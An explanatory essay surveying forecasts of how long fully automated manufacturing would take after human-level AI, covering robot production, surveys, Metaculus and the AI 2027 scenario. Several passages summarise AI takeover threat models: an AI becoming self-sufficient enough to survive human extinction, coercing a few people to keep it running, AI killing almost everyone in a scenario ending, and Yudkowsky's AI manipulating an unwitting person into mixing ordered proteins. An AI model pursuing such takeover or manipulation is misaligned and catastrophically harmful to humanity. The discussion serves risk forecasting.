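# How long after human-level AI would manufacturing be fully automated?

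## What the lag is and where the clock starts and stops

Fully automated manufacturing is production that needs no human labour to keep running or to expand. It covers mining, energy, construction and repair as well as the factory floor, because a plant with no workers inside still depends on people if human crews dig its ore and fix its machines. The lag is the time between AI matching human thinking and industry reaching that state, and many researchers expect AI to come first. The length of the lag affects how soon goods could become cheap and abundant, and how soon AI systems could survive without people.

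People usually expect a lag because developers can copy software faster than factories can build machines. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, whereas millions of humanoid robots would take years to build even after somebody had perfected the first one. They also expect physical work to take longer to automate because it is more varied and leaves much less data to train on. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimate the delays in AI's own supply chain. Training a leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new chip plants takes years.

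Published estimates of the lag range from a few months to several decades. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) gives the shortest, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues for the longest, against the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Growth models and counts of robot factories mostly suggest several years.

Some of that spread comes from disagreement about robots and governments, and a good deal of it comes from people starting and stopping the clock at different events.

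### Where the clock starts

Human-level AI here means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses roughly this test in his essay on growth after automation, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* (2026). The more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but its definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which, read literally, could include physical work such as bricklaying. Cotra, who quotes that definition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the term because she finds it vague. In January 2026 she was arguing with people who thought that Claude Opus 4.5, a model already on sale, basically qualified, which would mean the clock has been running for a year.

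When the clock starts depends partly on whether "remote work" includes operating robots. People already fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery from a distance, and operating a robot this way (teleoperation) is also a remote job. If such jobs count, an AI that can do all remote work can by definition operate a robot, so learning to control the robot's body happens before the clock starts and adds nothing to the lag. Binder thinks this holds in practice too. He argues that an AI good enough at real-time control and spatial reasoning for every other remote job should learn to operate a new machine much as a person does, passably within hours and proficiently within months. He concedes that one could define remote work to exclude operating machines. He doubts that the technology will develop that way, but this is a forecast that a definition can't settle.

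Superintelligence, a higher bar, is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Binder quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". Forecasts that start here tend to give a shorter lag, partly because better engineers are at work from the first day and partly because any robots and factories people built between human-level AI and superintelligence already exist. *AI 2027* starts the clock close to this bar, with AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

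Other estimates start the clock at a milestone in robotics or automation. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts when robots can do most manual tasks. Forethought's estimate of robot growth starts when AI can control robots as well as humans control their own bodies. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) starts later still, after full automation, and estimates how fast the economy could then grow. All three leave out the time it takes to get robots working well, so that time has to be added before their figures can be compared with a lag that starts when AI can do remote work.

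Some forecasts count from the present day. Lee's median of fifty years, for example, includes the wait for AI itself. He has also said he would not be surprised to see the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If they took the full ten years, his median would imply a lag of about forty years.

Forecasts that start the clock at the same event can still assume different amounts of AI labor. A thousand human-level AIs and a billion of them meet the same definition, but a billion would get more engineering done. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that forecasters should fix how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and which actuators they can use before estimating how long any technology would take. An actuator is any machine part that moves or applies force under control, such as a gripper or an excavator arm. Epoch AI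 found almost nobody doing this kind of work.

### Where it stops

Forecasts differ at least as much on where the clock stops as on where it starts. *AI 2027* uses a projected output of a million robots a month, counting vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. This milestone measures production, and human workers still install the equipment while AI systems watch through cameras and tell them where to put it. In Binder's growth model, the natural marker is the first doubling of energy output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that this would come about four years after AGI if AGI arrived today. Energy is a reasonable stand-in for the size of the whole economy because everything needs it and power plants are slow to multiply.

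Cotra's end event is the strictest. It requires an AI population, with its chips, power plants, mines and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Capability alone isn't enough, because if AI could run the power grid but people still did the job, the grid would fail when they died. The clock therefore runs until firms have actually put the machines to work. In one respect her test is easier than automating the whole economy, because a self-sustaining industry doesn't need restaurants or nurseries.

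None of these requires a robot that can build another robot by itself. Forethought describes many kinds of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole set.

Rising output can also be mistaken for progress toward full automation. Davidson and Hadshar expect an early phase of AI-directed human labour, in which people do manual work under step-by-step instruction from AI. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold with hardly any new robots, because workers might be twice as productive, better management might triple output, and the manual workforce might double once office jobs have gone. The estimate is loose, as they acknowledge, but if it is even half right, factory output could grow rapidly for years while the share of work that needs a human body barely changes. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole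 society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do.

Many of the numbers in this debate are doubling times, which are easy to mistake for lags. A doubling time is how long a stock or an output, such as robots or energy production, takes to double. At a continuous growth rate of *r* per year, it is ln 2 ÷ *r*, or about 0.69 ÷ *r*, years, so growth at 0.8 a year doubles the stock in a little over ten months. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling times of a self-reproducing robot stock would be on the order of a year, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

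That figure describes how fast the system grows once it works, but the time it takes to become large also depends on how much it must grow. Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so an industry that must grow a thousandfold needs about ten years if it doubles every year, and about five if it doubles every six months.

### Five sources of delay

The lag has five parts: learning to control robot bodies, designing the machines, building the first large fleet, rebuilding the industrial base around that fleet, and waiting for money and permission.

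Control comes first because an AI that can write a flawless maintenance manual may still be unable to control a robot well enough to do the maintenance. Cotra leans towards the view that today's humanoids are of so little use because of their AI rather than their bodies. If she is right, human-level AI would remove most of this part of the lag at once. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. He points to the human hand, with its dense touch sensors, and to wear. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor grinds down will not be worth its cost, however good its controller is.

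Where existing robot bodies are inadequate, better ones have to be designed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* separates having too few robots from not knowing which ones to build, a distinction many discussions skip. Industrial arms already exist in the millions, but nobody sells a general-purpose construction robot. According to Binder, this is because it would sit idle without a controller smart enough to run it. Somebody still has to choose its size and tools and make it survive rain and dirt.

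The first large robot fleet then needs factories, parts and trained staff. Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the whole effort, and find that building the plants alone takes six months to more than two years, depending on the country. Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to a hundred million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Robot production also depends on the supply of inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) describes the US economy as making too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, for rapid growth. Shifting that balance requires new smelters, machine-tool plants and power stations, each of which needs the products of the others.

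Money and permission are the hardest part of the lag to model. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. After seeing them work at a university, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects repair costs and thin margins. Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because that industry is keen to automate itself.

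How these delays combine matters as much as how long each one lasts. The durations below are invented for illustration and forecast nothing.

| Part of the lag | Length | In sequence | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to control robot bodies | 2 years | years 0–2 | years 0–2 |
| Designing the machines | 2 years | years 2–4 | years 0–2 |
| Waiting for money and permission | 3 years | years 4–7 | years 0–3 |
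| Building the first large fleet | 3 years | years 7–10 | years 1–4 |
| Rebuilding the industrial base | 4 years | years 10–14 | years 2–6 |
| **Total lag** | | **14 years** | **6 years** |

In the overlapping case, engineers start on designs the day the clock starts, and investors and regulators clear the first sites within a year. Factories begin making imperfect robots in year one, and those robots start work on mines and power plants in year two. Each task takes as long as it does in the sequential case. If there is no idle time, the total must be between the length of the longest part (four years here) and the sum of all five. Halving the design time cuts a year from the sequential total but may not change the overlapping total, because the fleet was already going into production on early designs.

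Binder firmly expects development and build-out to overlap, with designs improving during the several years that the build-out takes anyway and people doing whatever the machines cannot yet do. He notes that if automation cut the labour that construction needs to a tenth, the existing workforce could support a sector ten times the size. Lee's account is closer to a sequence, with a good prototype first and then a long increase in numbers, because he worries about reliability. A company that builds a million robots before their elbows are durable will have a million robots to repair. A strict sequence still looks unlikely. Firms are already building factories for humanoid robots, well before the robots can do much, so at least some investors will pay for overlap.

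In late 2026, AI is much further along in cognitive work than in physical work. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and AI systems produce original proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for years, as Binder recounts. Robot makers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, and sold most of them for research or marketing because they could do little useful work. Output is growing quickly. TrendForce, a market-research firm, forecast that China's output would nearly double in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. But Tesla had not disclosed any verified production units from its new Optimus line by its second-quarter earnings call, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

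The lag therefore depends on when human-level AI arrives. Binder suggests that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work and the industry making them could be much larger. In that case, a good part of the first fleet would exist before the clock started. If AGI arrived tomorrow, there would be tens of thousands of humanoids, most of them built for demonstrations and laboratories.

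## Surveys and forecasters' judgements

Taken at face value, the largest surveys of AI researchers imply a lag of about seventy years, even longer than Lee's. This figure is the gap between the answers to two questions that the research group AI Impacts first asked in 2016 and has repeated since. Both questions are about what machines could do, and both cover physical work. They therefore describe nearly the same event, and much of the gap may come from their wording.

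### The seventy-year gap

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in October 2023, and about 15% of those contacted took part. Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

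Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. It reaches 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, only ten years apart.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
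| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, which drew its sample from two conferences and had a response rate of 21%. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed that round's results as "coming soon".

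AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better than people and others when machines could do every job, so no respondent stated a gap between the two dates. The gap should be short, since jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task better than a person can presumably do every job. The first date comes after human-level AI as defined here, which requires only remote work, because "every task" also includes physical work such as wiring a house and running a lathe. The second comes before factories run on such machines, because it requires only that somebody could build them. Both dates therefore fall within the lag between human-level AI and fully automated manufacturing.

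Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the difference. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible misreadings. Respondents may have pictured physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instruction.

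Other answers in the survey count against the idea that people pictured physical work only in the second question, which would make part of the gap a real forecast of the lag. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named one in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). No manual trade was in the top five, although health care, in third place, includes surgery. Respondents also expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home in 17 years, five years before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. They seem to have had that order backwards, since AI systems already produce original proofs, but they evidently did not see physical work as the last obstacle.

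The answers were also sensitive to smaller changes in wording. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for a fixed year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reexamined the raw answers and found that, when asked about full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave it almost no chance and another thought it nearly certain. The 2116 figure is an average of these two groups, and few individuals hold a view close to it.

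Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. On that reading, the surveys contain no lag. He also found that six of the seven papers that reported either date gave only the earlier one, 2047, so many readers will not have seen the later date, 2116.

In a less famous part of the survey, which bears more directly on the lag, about 300 respondents judged what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was a 20% chance of dramatically faster global technological progress within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers are hard to reconcile with a seventy-year wait before machines could do every job. But faster technological progress is a much weaker outcome than fully automated factories.

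Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, seventeen years before the date in the larger survey. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and their views were typical of people who worry about AI safety.

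Surveys like these are good evidence of what informed people expect and how much they disagree. They are weaker evidence about factories, because machine-learning research doesn't teach people how long a smelter takes to build. The researchers have a respectable record on nearer-term questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 2016 round's forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them, taken together, "just right". But most of those milestones were software tasks such as translation and games, so a good record on them gives little reason to trust a forecast of a date in the next century.

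### Forecasts with and without robots

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, separates the two kinds of AI more clearly. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires only software that can pass a Turing test and do a few narrow tasks. Another question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires robotic skills, which the system must show by assembling a 1:8 scale model car. In late October 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the system with robotic skills, about three years later.

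| Question | Median | Forecasters | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | about 1,800 | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| Robots that can build a personal computer on their own | 13 August 2030 | 19 | Metaculus, after April 2026 |
| First general AI, with robotic skills | 8 November 2030 | about 1,900 | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | 53 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
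| Robots that can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | Metaculus, December 2026 |

Even this gap does not measure progress in robotics alone. The harder question also requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch the machine out, so some of the three years may be time needed to improve conversation. One announced system that can assemble one model car would meet the robotics requirement, so the gap covers the time from modest software to a first demonstration of dexterity and does not include mass production.

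Another Metaculus forecast has a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at thinking. That would put superintelligence in about January 2030, some ten months before the median date for an AI that can assemble a model car. The comparison is rough because the medians come from different groups of forecasters, and the range for the 28 months runs from under nine months to almost ten years. Still, many of these forecasters seem to expect robot skills to come well after thinking skills.

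The computer and house questions concern building work more directly. The house question belongs to a robotics series that Denain and Rivière announced with Metaculus in April 2026. Robots that could build a small house in 2032 would arrive about five years after weakly general AI. With so few people forecasting, a handful of new answers could move either date by a year or more. As of early December, 31 forecasters in the same series gave an 80% chance that before 2031 some state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. If they are right, a shortage of money may slow robotics less than Lee expects.

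These forecasts also change quickly, so a median given to the exact day is best read as what forecasters thought that month. A copy of the general-AI question that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 has a median of September 2032, almost two years later than the October figure. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. At some point after April 2026, they gave it a 74% chance.

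A few Metaculus questions ask about the world five years after AGI. The median forecasts are that world output will be growing by 7.4% a year and that about 40% of Americans will have a job, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. At that growth rate the economy would double in a little under ten years, whereas Forethought tentatively estimates that a self-reproducing stock of robots would first double in about one year. Only about thirty people answered each question, but their answers are consistent with industry still being far from full automation five years after AGI.

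Expert panels have so far added little on the lag between human-level AI and fully automated manufacturing. The best-known result from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A correction to *Introducing LEAP* makes clear that panelists were predicting what share of their colleagues would choose the "rapid" description in 2030, though the figure is easy to misread as the probability of rapid progress.

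### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Cotra and Lee give reasons for their forecasts in a debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI that could keep growing without people. Cotra chose this milestone partly because an AI would have to reach it before it could drive humanity extinct and carry on by itself. She thinks it will more likely than not be reached within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts include the time until human-level AI arrives. If Cotra is right, the lag after human-level AI is therefore under ten years, even if human-level AI already exists.

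She would also track a weaker milestone, the number of people AI still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing humans could keep a hostile AI running, so the danger would come well before full self-sufficiency. Lee doubts that the number will fall so far so soon, because the remaining jobs are spread across many places. Robots may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the other 1%, and someone else has to crawl under a house to connect a cable.

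Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether hardware or software holds robots back. Cotra compares humanoids to self-driving cars, where she thinks software was the harder problem. If the same is true of humanoids, the robots being built now already count towards the fleet, because better AI would make them useful. Lee doubts that their hardware is good enough, so he thinks the growth of a useful fleet hasn't started.

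Cotra asked Lee to suppose that everyone agreed the robot bodies were good enough and that output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that growth becomes fairly predictable once it gets going. If production starts from Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 humanoids for 2025, doubles every year, and no robots break down, the total would reach a million after six years of production, a hundred million after thirteen, and a billion after sixteen. Cotra's hypothetical therefore roughly matches Lee's estimate of ten to twenty years from working prototype to mass deployment, if the world needs as many robots as he thinks. Cotra believes millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size, while Lee has in mind a hundred million to a billion, which would take seven to ten years longer to reach.

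Lee also worries that robots will break down too often. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He grants that if a thousand robots were enough, an AI could keep repairing or replacing them, but he expects the world to need far more. For most tasks, a simpler machine already does 90% of the work more cheaply, with a person carrying parts to it, and he expects firms to keep choosing that combination for a long time.

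Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. She points out that language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects broad training on physical tasks to have a similar effect. The analogy depends on having enough physical data to train on, and Davidson and Hadshar see a shortage. Lee concedes that robots can make up for poor hands by being cheap and reliable. Such robots could still do most tasks, though people might have to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

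They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the right settings for one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge before then, since automating the work would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure it would be profitable. He says most routine work in chip plants is probably automated already, and replacing the remaining staff might not make a plant run any faster.

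Lee's thought experiment applies better to a sudden AI takeover of industry than to Cotra's forecast. In forecasting ten years, she assumes that firms will automate physical and mental work side by side, with experts still on hand while the machines learn. Lee's timeline of decades would be more plausible if AI had to take over industry overnight, or if firms automated only the profitable steps and neglected obscure suppliers.

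Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI might bypass robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines, which could then build what it needed. Lee thinks that enough smart AI would probably find something like this, but that it could take decades. He notes that people have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects but still cannot build a bird.

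Lee and Cotra both name evidence that would change their minds. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he is wrong. Denain and Rivière estimate that production has doubled about every six months since 2022, but from a tiny base. Lee is waiting for humanoids that firms can put straight into a growing share of ordinary jobs. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She also wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain, starting with how much work people still do by hand at the chipmaker TSMC.

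## Scenario forecasts that put the lag at months to a few years

Surveys and forecasting sites give dates without describing how the factories would get built. A scenario forecast describes one path in order, with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in this form. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until late 2027, when the story splits into two endings. OpenBrain races ahead in one, and in the other it slows down for a few months to rebuild its AI in a form people can check. Most of the detail about robots comes from the slowdown ending.

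### From car plants to a million robots a month

The dates below combine the two endings. Scott Alexander, a co-author, gives the date for human-level AI in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman quotes the passage about 2030 in *When Decades Become Days*, his critique in Second Thoughts.

| Date | Event | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | AI passes the human level | Both |
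| February 2028 | AI beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task, and OpenBrain starts buying car factories | Slowdown |
| May 2028 | New robots match human dexterity for most kinds of movement | Slowdown |
| Mid-2028 | Projected output reaches a million robots a month | Slowdown |
| Early 2030 | Robot industry fills its special zones and large parts of the ocean | Race |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost everyone and carries on alone | Race |

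Mass production of robots therefore comes about five months after AI overtakes the experts, but full automation takes longer. In June 2028 factories are still recruiting people to work round the clock, and in 2029 a world where AIs and robots do almost everything is still "a few years" off. Only the race ending reaches Cotra's strict end point, an AI industry that can continue without people. This happens by mid-2030, three years after AI passes the human level and about two and a half years after superintelligence.

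The robot figure starts from US car production, which is about a million cars a month. If OpenBrain bought a tenth of the car plants, and each converted line made one robot where it used to make one car, the company would get 100,000 robots a month. Kokotajlo and his colleagues then project a million a month by the middle of the year, which at one robot per car would take every car plant in the country. They don't show how they get from the smaller number to the larger. They add in a footnote that the total covers every new kind of robot, and that conversion goes quickly because AIs manage every supplier and worker. Fast conversion could explain why the plants are ready early, but it doesn't explain why each one makes ten times as much.

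Building smaller machines might close the gap. A Tesla weighs about two tons and a humanoid robot weighs a few per cent of that, so a plant could perhaps build several robots in place of each car. But weight is a poor guide to the work involved, because a humanoid has dozens of motorised joints. The million also includes autonomous vehicles, which are as heavy as cars.

A million a month is twelve million a year, or 750 times the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate firms built in 2025. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that rate in about 2030, or in about 2035 if it doubled once a year. The comparison is rough because humanoids are only part of the scenario's total, but it suggests that superhuman management has to bring mass production forward by about two to seven years.

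### What the scenario assumes

Kokotajlo and his colleagues assume that by May 2028, three months after the first factory purchases, AIs will have made decades of progress in designing robots and machines. The AIs will still need physical experiments, but far fewer than human engineers would, because they will have excellent simulations and a large supply of data from robots already at work. That data is assumed to come from large fleets that Tesla and other companies will have built by 2027. The fleets are one of the few assumptions we can already check, and they look doubtful, since Tesla had not disclosed any verified Optimus output by mid-2026.

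Robots become dexterous on the same schedule. The new ones pass a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak by walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee. Large AIs in data centres drive the robots over the internet, and smaller AIs on board handle simple jobs when the connection fails. The scenario resolves most of Lee's doubts about robot hands only by assuming the robots are dexterous, and it leaves his doubts about wear unresolved because it has no figure for how long the machines run before they need repair.

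In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so a fraction of a per cent of its shares would pay for the factories (half a per cent is $50 billion). The factories' owners are eager to sell because they expect huge profits from the new designs. That seems reasonable if investors value an AI company so highly. But a car plant depends on hundreds of suppliers, and buying the plant doesn't convert those suppliers to making parts for the new designs.

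In the scenario, the US and China loosen regulation because each fears the other. Both announce special economic zones for AI-run industry "without the usual red tape". The announcements come in the same month that OpenBrain starts buying plants, and the zones are operating by May.

The least demanding assumption is that people install the equipment, so the first wave of factories doesn't need capable robots. An appendix compares the process to the conversion of industry in the Second World War, but at about five times the speed.

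After that, robots help to build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one. Up to that point, it can buy ore and energy from human suppliers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the robot economy might double in size in less than a year. For comparison, they cite Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes about 750,000 vehicles a year, weighing 1.5 million tons in total. They use its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building to estimate that the plant weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

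The comparison is optimistic because the Shanghai factory assembles steel, glass and chips made in other plants. A fair test would also count the weight of those plants and of the mines and power stations that supply them. Cars are also easier to make than the presses and machine tools used to make them.

Newman's critique is mainly about AI research, but part of it applies to robots. He doubts that AI can become superhuman at everything inside a laboratory, without slow feedback from the world. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, goes back about twenty years, and its engineers were still finding surprises in 2024. When the company rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars crowded in at night and honked at one another, which nobody on the team seems to have expected. Robots in mines and chip plants will meet many more such surprises, and AIs can't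 simulate a problem that they haven't encountered and that isn't in their data. Newman also cites a rule of thumb from the Google engineer Jeff Dean, that a distributed computer system generally needs a redesign each time it grows a hundredfold. If anything similar holds for robot production, 750-fold growth would require at least one redesign.

Given AI as capable as *AI 2027* describes, plus money, open zones and willing workers, the scenario's order of events mostly makes sense, apart from the missing factor of ten. That doesn't make it likely, because each added step could fail. If five steps each had an 80% chance and were independent, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The true odds would be better than that because real steps are linked. For example, a government frightened enough to open the zones would probably also help pay for the factories. But those odds can't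 be worked out from the scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the AI progress they describe for 2027 roughly their median guess, and think it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

### Aschenbrenner's order of events

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described a similar sequence in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected developers to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human AI researchers, which could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Superintelligence might follow human-level AI in less than a year. Superintelligent systems would "solve robotics" soon afterwards and make dramatic leaps in other sciences within years, and an industrial explosion would follow. He gave no robot count or construction schedule for that explosion, so he was predicting the order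 of events more than the length of the lag.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI can become superintelligent even if robotics is hard. AI researchers work entirely on computers, so AI can automate their jobs without robots. That leaves robotics for superintelligent AI to solve later.

He also accepts the economic lesson that if you automate 70% of something, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. His best guess is that this delays automated AI research by only a couple of years. Such bottlenecks probably cause a longer delay in industry, where the leftover jobs are more varied and scattered, as Lee's example of the Chilean mine suggests.

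### Skipping the factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the risks of superintelligence, thinks a superintelligence might not need robot factories. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuades an unwitting person to mix the results in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds better machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Yudkowsky offers this as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, and gives no schedule. The broader idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule goes back to engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

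The best evidence for the shortcut is how quickly living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours. Forethought points out that fruit flies, which have brains and can do fairly complicated things, can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones. A replicator could also start very small, since forty doublings turn one gram into about a million tonnes. That would take forty days at one doubling a day, or a little over four and a half years at the rat's pace. Ordering DNA from a firm also requires no mine, power station or permit for a new plant.

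The first objection is that nobody has built anything like this. An AI would have to learn how its molecules interact, and if its simulations weren't accurate enough, it would have to wait for real proteins to fold and real cells to grow. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one at a time because its fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler and his allies answered that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, build molecules without fingers. Smalley later objected that biology works in water and cannot make steel, aluminium or silicon crystals.

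That last objection matters most for the lag, because AI runs on chips and a fast-growing alga would not make them. Forethought has a similar concern that bacteria may be too simple a starting point for complex machines, so it looks at animals with brains. It puts nanotechnology (machines built at a very small scale) in a third stage, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories, but says AI might develop it sooner. *AI 2027* also starts with car plants, and mentions algae that double twice a day only as an eventual possibility.

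The shortcut is a reason to keep some probability on a lag of months. How much depends on how far superhuman reasoning can replace laboratory trials, which we can't learn from bacteria.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their dates several times. They first moved them later, to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

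The forecasters then moved their timelines earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, his median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research.

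These dates are all for software, so they change when the lag starts but not how long it lasts. If the physical part also ran at 75% speed, its three years would become four, but a score based on things like coding and revenue isn't evidence of how fast anyone can convert a car plant. The group has also clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they are a poor guide to calendar dates if governments do intervene.

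Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, adjusts the forecast of the group's model to make the later stages of AI progress faster, mainly because he expects AI to speed up hardware design and production and automate the wider economy.

### A plan that caps robot production

In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and China make a deal that each can verify, pause AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like the plan a 5 to 20% chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander rhetorically describes the unslowed alternative as "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033".

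The deal also limits physical growth. AI-enabled industry must stay inside monitored special zones, and robot production can grow no more than fourfold a year. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If the cap quadruples each year, it would be 5 million in 2030 and a little over 1 million in 2029. Permits would be nearly worthless if firms didn't want to build faster than the cap allows, so Kokotajlo's group evidently thinks unrestricted production would more than quadruple each year.

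Alexander explains why two rivals might agree to such a limit. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years.

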